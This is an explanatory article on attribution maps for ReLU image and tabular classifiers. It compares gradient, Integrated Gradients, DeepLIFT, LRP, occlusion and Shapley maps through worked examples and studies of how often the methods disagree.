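# Choosing a stable attribution map for a ReLU network: do the methods agree with one another and with people?

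## What an attribution map of a ReLU network is

An attribution map gives each part of an input a number that measures how much that part mattered to one output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small patches, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap over the image. In radiology, a typical setting, researchers lay these maps over mammograms, and readers take a bright area on a tumour as evidence that the classifier's malignancy score depends on the tumour. Older papers call them saliency maps or sensitivity maps.

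Researchers have devised dozens of ways to compute the numbers in an attribution map, and different methods often produce different maps of the same decision. When an image classifier recognizes a dog, one map may highlight the dog's face and another the grass beside it. It is easier to choose among the methods if you know something about what the network computes, because a ReLU network has an unusually simple structure around any single input.

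### One affine function per region

Each layer of a ReLU network takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and adds a constant to each sum. Between layers, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs, one per class, are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. An attribution map explains a single output, called the score, which is normally the logit of one class. Using a logit rather than a probability matters because the probability of "dog" also changes when the logit for "wolf" changes, and because softmax is a curved function, so the simple structure described below holds only for logits.

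A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see it. Let

score = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1).

At the input (2, 0.5), the two sums are 2.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the score simplifies to −x₁ + 5x₂ + 3, which is 3.5. At (2, 1.5), the second sum is −0.5, so its ReLU outputs zero and the score is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is 7. Each formula is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

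The same bookkeeping works at any depth. For a given input, the ReLUs of a layer act like a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each unit whose sum is positive and a 0 for each other unit. With two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and constants b₁, b₂, b₃, the logits are

W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃),

and the row for the chosen class has the form

score(x) = w(x)·x + b(x).

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) write this out for any number of layers. They also cover convolutional and residual layers and average and max pooling, so their account applies to many standard image classifiers.

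The weights w(x) depend on x only through the pattern of ones and zeros in the D matrices. All inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which is convex with flat sides, and w and b are constant within it. Inside a region, w(x) is the gradient of the score, the list of its partial derivatives with respect to each input feature. The gradient map is this list arranged in the shape of the image.

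Inside a region, the gradient is exact, so any change of the input that stays within the region changes the score by w times that change. This is not guaranteed to hold past the region's edge. In the small network above, the formula that holds at (2, 0.5) predicts a score of 8.5 at (2, 1.5), but the network outputs 7. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example with a single ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). For every x above 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. A gradient map at x = 3 would therefore give x no importance, although lowering x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

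The guarantee's reach depends on the size of the region, and a network has many regions. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020), the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, and in trained networks the number typically grows as a power of the number of ReLUs, with the input dimension as the exponent. An image has a thousand dimensions or more, so nobody can list all the regions of a working classifier. Finding w(x) for one image, however, takes only one forward and one backward pass.

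### Three families, and what they compare the input with

Gradient methods take the partial derivatives of the score at the input, or average them over several inputs. Relevance propagation divides the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using a fixed rule, until every pixel has a share. Removal methods replace a pixel or patch and record how much the score changes. The simplest is occlusion, which slides a patch across the image.

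An image has no empty pixels, so removing a pixel means replacing it with a value from a reference input, called the baseline. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, because it averages gradients along a line from the baseline to the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual candidates: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. Even the plain gradient map, which needs no baseline, compares the image with images infinitesimally close to it.

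The baseline can determine the result regardless of what the network has learned. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value zero, any method that multiplies its result by the pixel values gives the ball an attribution of zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does the same, because it multiplies by the difference between image and baseline. With a white baseline, the background would get zero instead.

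### From numbers to a picture

For a colour image, these methods give each pixel three attributions, one per colour channel, which have to be merged into a single value to make a heatmap. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of merging them on photographs of barley grains: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. (Summing the channels gives the same picture as the mean, up to a factor of three.) The choice can change which pixels stand out. A pixel with attributions of +0.4 for red, −0.4 for green and 0 for blue has a mean of 0 and vanishes from the map, but it may be among the brightest if the map uses the largest absolute value, which is 0.4.

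Taking absolute values also discards the sign, which distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it. Whether the sign is useful depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so a positive gradient means that brightening a pixel would favour the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are balls. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs.

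The colour scale also affects how a map looks. A few pixels typically have gradients far above the rest, and if the brightest colour goes to the largest value, nearly everything else comes out black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Tětková and colleagues recommend using one scale for the whole set of images, because when each map has its own, a map of tiny attributions looks as strong as a map of large ones. Red marks pixels that raise the score in the heatmaps of *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), but pixels that lower it in those of Tětková and colleagues.

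Smoothing belongs only partly on this list. Blurring a finished heatmap only changes how it is displayed, but SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. They did this because the derivative with respect to a single pixel can vary widely between two images that look identical to a person. The average combines gradients from many linear regions around the image, so it measures something other than the gradient at the image itself; the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as slightly less local. The averaged maps look better, which Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye on 200 images. They acknowledged that the speckle in raw gradient maps might be a faithful description of what the network does.

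### What "right" can mean

That admission touches on the main difficulty in choosing a map, which is that a map can be right by some criteria and wrong by others. Agreement means that the map resembles other maps of the same decision, by some stated measure. Stability means that it stays much the same under a stated small change to the input, the settings or the training run. Faithfulness means that it reflects what the network actually computes. A map can also suit people in two ways. It is plausible if it matches what they would mark or find convincing, and useful if it makes them better at some task.

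Two maps can disagree without either being wrong. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient ranks the second investment far higher, which is correct for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the person had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, so ranking the investments by contribution would put the first higher. Agreement between maps doesn't prove they are good, either. Ancona and colleagues also show that in a ReLU network one common form of relevance propagation gives the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input, so a match between those two isn't independent confirmation.

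Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a map that marks the centre of every image never changes. An exact gradient map, however, can jump as the input crosses the edge of a region and be correct on both sides. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies a common assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. This assumption fits ReLU networks poorly, since nearly equal scores can come from quite different weights.

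A stability score depends on the attribution method as well as the network. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three chest X-ray classifiers and measured how much the highlighted areas before and after fine-tuning overlapped, using 2,430 images that all three had classified correctly both times. Under a method called LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable network, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. Under the closely related Grad-CAM++, the order reversed, with 0.64 for InceptionV3 and 0.69 for DenseNet201. Some of the change in the maps may accurately reflect how fine-tuning changed the network, and overlap doesn't show how much.

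People most often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a viewer. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes a common way to score it, which is to count how many of the pixels the map marks as important fall inside an outline that a person has drawn around the object. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the map. That seems right, and it means that a test of faithfulness has to intervene on the network or its input.

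*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tests the same maps for faithfulness to the classifier and for whether they locate the cancer. It covers 1,345 mammogram views with a cancer and three classifiers, one of which, ResNet-50, is a ReLU network. In 94 to 99 per cent of views, painting over the pixels that a map ranked highest lowered the malignancy score more than painting over those it ranked lowest. This is a weak test of faithfulness, so passing it does not make the maps accurate. The peak of the map from Grad-CAM, a coarse method that works on the last convolutional layer, landed on or within 5 mm of the cancer in only 58 per cent of cases in non-dense breasts and 44 per cent in dense ones. But some of the misses may correctly reflect what the classifier used, in which case a radiologist would mark the map as wrong when the classifier was at fault. Filling in the cancer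 with surrounding tissue affected the score less in dense breasts, which suggests that the classifiers relied on the cancer less there.

A map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation is highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though every map misdescribes how the classifier works. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), participants tried to predict an image classifier's answers. Saliency maps improved their predictions on images the classifier got wrong but worsened them on images it got right. If the two effects were of similar size, such maps would make people's predictions worse overall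 for any classifier that is right more than half the time.

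## Deciding what the map should measure

Choosing an attribution map means deciding what it should measure, and there are three main options. Local sensitivity is how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Contribution is a feature's share of the difference between the input's score and a baseline's score. The effect of removal is how much the score changes when one feature's value is replaced and the others stay the same. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace most of the disagreement between common methods to this choice, and in particular to the baseline.

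Another small network shows how far the candidates can diverge:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂

At the input (4, 1), the two sums are 4 and 3. Both ReLUs leave them unchanged, so the score f is 8 − 3 = 5. Within this linear region, the network simplifies to f = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. At the input (0, 0), the sums are −1 and 0, so both ReLUs output 0 and the score is 0.

### Local sensitivity

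The gradient map measures local sensitivity:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here R is the attribution of feature i. The simplified formula gives the map (1, 3) at (4, 1), so x₂ ranks first. Raising x₂ by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the same increase in x₁.

Gradients are rates, so they depend on the units of the features. Pixels share one scale, but the columns of a table usually don't. Converting a length from metres to centimetres and adjusting the network to match shrinks the gradient for that column by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction.

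### Contribution relative to a baseline

Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This removes the dependence on units because the factor of 100 cancels. At (4, 1) the map is (4 × 1, 1 × 3) = (4, 3), so x₁ now ranks first.

The two attributions sum to 7, although the score rises by only 5, from 0 at zero input. The difference comes from the constant −2 in f = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, which is the −1 inside h₁ doubled by the output weight. This constant doesn't belong to either feature, so Gradient×Input leaves it out. A sum of 7 would be correct if the formula at (4, 1) held all the way down to (0, 0), because the score would then rise from −2 to 5. But the network outputs 0 at (0, 0) because h₁ switches off on the way.

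Integrated Gradients takes the switch into account, because it averages the gradient over the whole line from the baseline x̄ to the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

From (0, 0) to (4, 1), the line runs through the points (4α, α), where the sum inside h₁ is 5α − 1. For the first fifth of the way this sum is negative, so h₁ is off, the score is −x₁ + x₂ and the gradient is (−1, 1). For the other four fifths the gradient is (1, 3). The averages are

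- for x₁: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6
- for x₂: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6

Multiplying by the inputs, 4 and 1, gives (2.4, 2.6). The top feature is again x₂, by a small margin. The attributions sum to 5, which is the score minus the score at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of the derivatives, each multiplied by its feature's difference xᵢ − x̄ᵢ. Adding up those changes along the line gives the total change in the score. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey, so any gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the score is a sign of too few steps.

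DeepLIFT aims at the same total with a single backward pass. Its formula, and those for relevance propagation below, need some notation. Let aᵢ be the value of unit i in one layer (in the first layer, the input xᵢ), wᵢⱼ the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and bⱼ the constant of unit j, usually called its bias. Unit j forms the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ and outputs aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). A bar marks the same quantity when the network receives the baseline. DeepLIFT starts with f(x) − f(x̄) at the output and, under its Rescale rule, passes it back in proportion to how much each unit changed the next sum:

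Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ(aᵢ − āᵢ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)] · Rⱼ

Ancona and colleagues prove that this is the same as computing a modified gradient and multiplying it by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ. The modified gradient replaces the slope of each ReLU, which is 0 or 1, with the ratio (aⱼ − āⱼ)/(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ). Between (0, 0) and (4, 1), the sum in h₁ rises from −1 to 4 while its output rises from 0 to 4, so the ratio is 4/5. For h₂ it is 3/3 = 1. The modified derivatives are 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. Multiplying them by the input changes, 4 and 1, again gives the map (2.4, 2.6).

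Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT match in a network with one hidden layer, because the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the line, so DeepLIFT's ratio equals the ReLU's average slope. With more layers they can differ, since the product of average slopes need not equal the average of the slopes' product. Ancona and colleagues still found the two methods very highly correlated on most of their tasks. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies features together, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness.

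### Relevance propagation, and when it is a gradient method

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, has several rules for dividing the score among the units of each layer. The ε rule makes each share proportional to what a unit contributed to the next sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼaᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by values close to zero. With ε near 0, the score of 5 at (4, 1) splits into 8 for h₁ and −3 for h₂. The sum of 4 inside h₁ consists of 4 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, so its relevance of 8 splits into 8, 2 and −2. The sum of 3 inside h₂ consists of 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so its relevance of −3 splits into −4 and 1. In total, x₁ receives 8 − 4 = 4, x₂ receives 2 + 1 = 3, and the bias receives −2.

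This is the Gradient×Input map. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two match in ReLU networks by neglecting ε and working backwards from the output.

1. Suppose that the relevance of every unit in some layer equals its value times the derivative of the score with respect to it: Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1.
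2. Insert this into the ε rule, leaving out ε. The relevance of a unit in the layer below is Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ.
3. For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. Those are also the two values of its derivative.
4. The expression after aᵢ is therefore the chain rule for ∂f/∂aᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ. The layer below now has the property assumed in step 1, so the argument repeats until it reaches the inputs, where it gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

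Step 3 fails for other nonlinearities. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its inputs sum to 0, so the ratio of output to sum becomes very large when the sum is close to 0. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε did not produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

Their second result adds DeepLIFT. In a ReLU network without biases, an input of zeros makes every sum and every output zero. With that input as the baseline, DeepLIFT's ratio (aⱼ − āⱼ)/(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ) reduces to aⱼ/zⱼ, and the method gives the same map as LRP-ε. Integrated Gradients from zero also gives this map, because scaling the input by a positive number scales every sum by that number, so no ReLU switches on the way from zero and the gradient stays constant. Without the −1 in h₁, the score at (4, 1) is 7, and all four methods give (4, 3).

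Whether LRP-ε differs from Gradient×Input depends on how it treats biases. The proof that the two are equivalent includes the bias bⱼ in the denominator, so the bias absorbs some relevance. Sarpong and Commey leave bⱼ out of the basic rule and limit the equivalence to networks without biases. In the worked network, their version divides the relevance of 8 at h₁ into 6.4 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂, with none going to the bias. The map becomes (2.4, 2.6), the same as DeepLIFT's. Two programs that both call their method LRP can therefore rank the features in opposite orders. A large ε also breaks the equivalence. With ε = 1, the map is about (2.8, 2.0).

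Two other rules differ from Gradient×Input by design. The αβ rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α · (wᵢⱼaᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ(wₖⱼaₖ)⁺ + β · (wᵢⱼaᵢ)⁻ / Σₖ(wₖⱼaₖ)⁻] · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

The superscripts keep only the positive or only the negative contributions. (Some papers reverse the sign of β. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) writes the condition as α − β = 1.) With α = 1 and β = 0, h₂ receives no relevance because its contribution is negative. All 5 units go to h₁, which passes 4 to the first input and 1 to the second, so the map is (4, 1).

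With α = 2 and β = −1, h₁ receives 10 and h₂ receives −5. h₁ passes 16 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, and h₂ passes −10 to x₁ and +5 to x₂. The map is (6, 9), with −10 left for the bias, and x₂ now ranks first instead of a distant second. A paper that reports an LRP-αβ map without giving α and β omits information that can decide the ranking.

The γ rule is milder. It takes the ε rule and replaces every weight w with w + γ·max(0, w), treating biases the same way, which amplifies positive contributions when the inputs are positive:

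Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / (Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) + bⱼ + γbⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

For the example network, the γ rule gives the Gradient×Input map, (4, 3), at γ = 0 and a map of about (4.2, 1.5) at γ = 1. As γ grows, the map approaches (4, 1), which is the αβ rule's result with α = 1.

### The effect of removal

Occlusion needs no derivatives, only one more run of the network for each feature:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x̄ᵢ)

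Replacing x₁ with the baseline value of zero gives f(0, 1) = 0, a drop of 5. Replacing x₂ with zero gives f(4, 0) = 6 − 4 = 2, a drop of 3. The occlusion map is therefore (5, 3), and x₁ ranks first again. The top feature changes at each step from the gradient to Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, even though all four maps are computed correctly.

The drops sum to 8, more than the whole score. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) explains such totals by splitting a score into effects that features have alone and effects they have only in combination. Starting from (0, 0), raising x₁ alone to 4 lifts the score from 0 to 2, and raising x₂ alone to 1 leaves it at 0. Raising both lifts it to 5, so 3 of the 5 comes from the combination. Occlusion credits all 3 to each feature, so x₁ gets 2 + 3 = 5 and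 x₂ gets 0 + 3 = 3.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides an interaction equally among the features involved. Here it gives (3.5, 1.5), which sums to 5 just as the Integrated Gradients map does. But it ranks x₁ far ahead, while Integrated Gradients puts x₂ slightly ahead. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division of the score, and find that both methods satisfy all three. Completeness and principles of that kind rule out some maps, then, but they leave open which feature comes first. (Their theory relies on smooth functions, and they apply it to ReLU networks only by analogy with a smooth approximation of the ReLU.)

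For images, people usually replace patches because a single pixel rarely matters much. What the map measures then depends on the patch size. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Replacing patches is also slow because each one needs its own forward pass.

Removing a feature can reveal effects that the other methods miss. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). x₁ stands for chest pain, and x₂ for pain that gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a cardiac cause less likely. For a patient with both, the sum is −0.1, so the output and the gradient are both 0. Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, and Integrated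 Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline all give both features an attribution of 0. But without x₂ the output would be 0.9, so occlusion gives x₂ an attribution of −0.9.

Occlusion still assigns x₁ zero attribution, because x₂ alone is enough to keep the unit off. Dejl and colleagues propose a method that tracks positive and negative influences separately, so both symptoms appear. In the fully connected networks they examined, an average of 49 per cent of neurons had conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. Conflicts like the one in the heart attack example are therefore not rare, though some may have little effect on the final score.

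### What moving the baseline does

Contribution and removal both depend on the baseline. Suppose the average input to the worked network is (3, 1), and we use it as the baseline instead of zero. The score there is 4, so only 1 unit remains to divide between the features, and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). The gradient is three times as large for x₂ as for x₁, but x₂ now gets zero attribution because it is at its average.

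Gradient×Input has no setting for the baseline, but preprocessing can change it. If an engineer subtracts (3, 1) from every input and adjusts the biases to keep the scores the same, the input (4, 1) becomes (1, 0). The gradient is still (1, 3), so Gradient×Input changes from (4, 3) to (1, 0). Zero is also a different shade in different image classifiers. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images from −1 to 1, which makes zero mid-grey, but zero is black in a classifier with pixels from 0 to 1.

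A baseline far from the data causes another problem. Sarpong and Commey point out that the line from a zero baseline can start outside the range of the training data, where nothing has constrained the network's gradients. In the worked network, x₂ ranked above x₁ under Integrated Gradients only because the derivative for x₁ was −1 along the first fifth of the line. If no real input falls there, the ranking depends on behaviour that the network never shows in use.

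Koenen and Wright studied the baseline in a setting where the true effects are known. They generated data from the equation

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₁ and X₂ follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and variance 1, X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, X₄ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and the noise is standard normal. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 cases, computed attributions for 1,000 new ones, and sorted the methods into four groups.

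- Prediction-sensitive methods are the gradient and its noise-averaged variant SmoothGrad. Attributions for X₁, X₂ and X₄ were close to 1 in every case, whatever the value of the feature.
- Fixed-reference methods, such as Gradient×Input and the LRP rules, have a built-in baseline, usually zero.
- Reference-based methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, let the user choose the baseline.
- Shapley-based methods, such as DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, average the results over many baselines drawn from the data.

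The consequences are easiest to see in a single case. For X = (1, 2, 1, 1), a network that had learned the equation perfectly would have these attributions, which follow from the equation by arithmetic:

| Quantity | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient×Input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
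| Expected Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

X₂ drops from first place to last when the baseline moves from zero to the mean. Its value of 2 adds 2 to the prediction compared with a value of zero, but nothing compared with a typical case. X₁ keeps its attribution because its mean is zero. For X₃, the two baselines that represent a typical case give different results. The square of its mean is 0.25 and the mean of its square is 1, so its squared value of 1 is above the first and equal to the second. Gradient×Input doubles the contribution of X₃ because the derivative of X₃² is 2X₃.

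In a larger simulation, Koenen and Wright used 12 features with equal effects and trained 200 networks for each setting. They measured how well the attributions for each feature correlated with its true effects across the test cases. Gradients did badly, as expected, because the derivative of a linear effect is constant and doesn't change with the feature's value. LRP-αβ did little better than guessing on nonlinear effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline did worse on nonlinear effects when the features were not centred on zero, but using the mean as the baseline reversed most of that decline.

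The gradient did well on another task, in which only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. Koenen and Wright checked whether the 10 largest attributions in each case belonged to those 10 features. Gradients were almost perfect for linear effects. Integrated Gradients with a mean baseline was clearly weaker, probably in part because an important feature gets almost no attribution in any case where its value is near its mean.

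These results have two limitations. First, the maps were compared with the equations rather than the networks, and the networks learned some equations better than others. They explained about 92 per cent of the variance for linear effects but only 57 to 60 per cent for effects with jumps. A low correlation can therefore come from a faithful map of a network that learned its equation poorly. Second, the equations contain no interactions. Without interactions, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give the same map for a given baseline, so the simulations isolate the effect of the baseline but do not help in choosing among (5, 3), (2.4, 2.6) and (3.5, 1.5).

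### Matching the quantity to the question

Each of these quantities suits a different question about the input (4, 1):

| What the reader wants to know | Quantity | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would the score respond to a small change in this feature? | Gradient | (1, 3) | – |
| What does each feature add in the formula that holds at this input? | Gradient×Input, LRP-ε | (4, 3) | 7 |
| How does the change in score since the baseline divide up if all features move together? | Integrated Gradients, with DeepLIFT as a fast approximation | (2.4, 2.6) | 5 |
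| How does it divide up if features change one at a time, averaged over every order? | Shapley value | (3.5, 1.5) | 5 |
| How much would the score drop if only this feature took its baseline value? | Occlusion | (5, 3) | 8 |

Someone looking for the smallest change that would flip a decision needs the first row. A radiologist checking whether a classifier would still report cancer without the tumour needs the last row, with the whole tumour as one patch and healthy tissue as the baseline. The middle rows suit a reader who wants to account for the total score, but the third and fourth are meaningful only if there is a sensible baseline for the data. LRP-αβ and LRP-γ are not in the table because they don't correspond to an equally simple question about the score. Their numbers depend on how much extra weight the user gives positive evidence, so their use has to be justified by testing the maps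 they produce.

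## Measuring whether two methods agree

Two maps of the same decision can differ for reasons that have little to do with the attribution methods, such as the rule for merging colour channels. A fair comparison keeps these details the same for both maps.

1. Both methods explain the same score, such as the logit for "dog", rather than a logit in one map and a probability in the other.
2. Both maps cover the same features. A map of pixels and a map of patches have no common list to compare. In tables, engineers often split a category, such as a type of criminal charge, into several columns of zeros and ones. Koenen and Wright add up the attributions of those columns so that each category has a single number.
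3. Both maps follow the same sign convention. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (3, 2, 1) rank the features identically by absolute value but not by signed value, because −2 then comes last.
4. The same rule merges the colour channels of both maps.
5. Sampling error is small. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking each method against a run of the same method with more samples or steps.

The baseline is harder to classify because it is part of what a map measures. Sarpong and Commey also want it to match, and would report a substantive disagreement only if the maps still differ after all the matching.

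### Six measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) based their measures on what practitioners regard as disagreement. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their work at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree.

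Nearly all of them (24) thought the numbers could not be compared across methods. Instead, they looked at which features ranked highest (21 people), usually the top 5 to 10, and whether the top features had the same signs (19) and order (18). Many also checked the relative order of particular features (16), such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

The six measures are based on these habits. The first four use the k features with the largest absolute attributions in each map, and the last two can use either all n features or a selection of them.

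| Measure | Definition | Example | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k feature agreement | Features in both top-k sets, divided by k | 1 | 0.6 |
| Top-k rank agreement | Features in both sets with the same rank, divided by k | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Top-k sign agreement | Features in both sets with the same sign, divided by k | 2/3 | 0.3 |
| Top-k signed-rank agreement | Features in both sets with the same rank and sign, divided by k | 0 | 0.1 |
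| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order, divided by n(n − 1)/2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the example, one map ranks five features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The maps agree on the sign of every feature except feature 3. With k = 3, both maps have features 1, 2 and 3 on top, so feature agreement is 1. Only feature 3 has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Its sign differs, so signed-rank agreement is 0. Across all five features, four move by one place each, so Σdᵢ² is 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs change order (1 and 2, and 4 and 5), so pairwise agreement is also 0.8.

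The same two maps can therefore agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version of rank agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. In the example, this raises the score from 0.33 to 0.78, and agreement was also higher in their experiments. Some studies use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, which is 0.6 here.

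The last column of the table shows the average result for maps that rank five features and assign their signs at random. These values depend on k and n, so an agreement of 0.6 may be well above chance on one measure but not on another.

### How much common methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, make copies of the input with random groups of features removed, run the model on them and fit a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the input, while KernelSHAP weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

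| Data | Features | Test cases | Model | ReLU network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, risk scores of criminal defendants | 7 columns | 1,198 | Network with hidden layers of 50, 100 and 50 units | Yes |
| German Credit, loan risk | 20 columns | 200 | Same design | Yes |
| Both tables | As above | As above | Logistic regression, random forest, boosted trees | No |
| AG_News, sentences from news articles | Words | 7,600 | LSTM, a recurrent network | No |
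| PASCAL VOC, photographs | Pixels or superpixels | 1,449 | ResNet-18 | Yes |

They increased the number of samples until the maps hardly changed, so sampling error should explain little of the disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues set k to 5 for the COMPAS network, which has seven features. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other measures, partly because of chance. Two random sets of five features share 3.6 on average, which gives a feature agreement of 0.71, while random orders give an average rank agreement of only 0.14. Krishna and colleagues treat any agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, so for feature agreement on this dataset the threshold is barely above chance.

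Rank agreement fell as k increased. Random orders would give the same expected value for every k, so the fall means the methods agreed more about the first few features than about those further down. Averages also hide differences between individual defendants. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, so features high in one map tended to be low in the other.

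The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The four pairings between those two groups agreed less. This pattern held across measures, values of k and models.

Disagreement was often stronger on German Credit, and Krishna and colleagues thought its larger number of features might be the reason. They tested this on networks for two more datasets, with up to 128 features, and saw no drastic change overall. But LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

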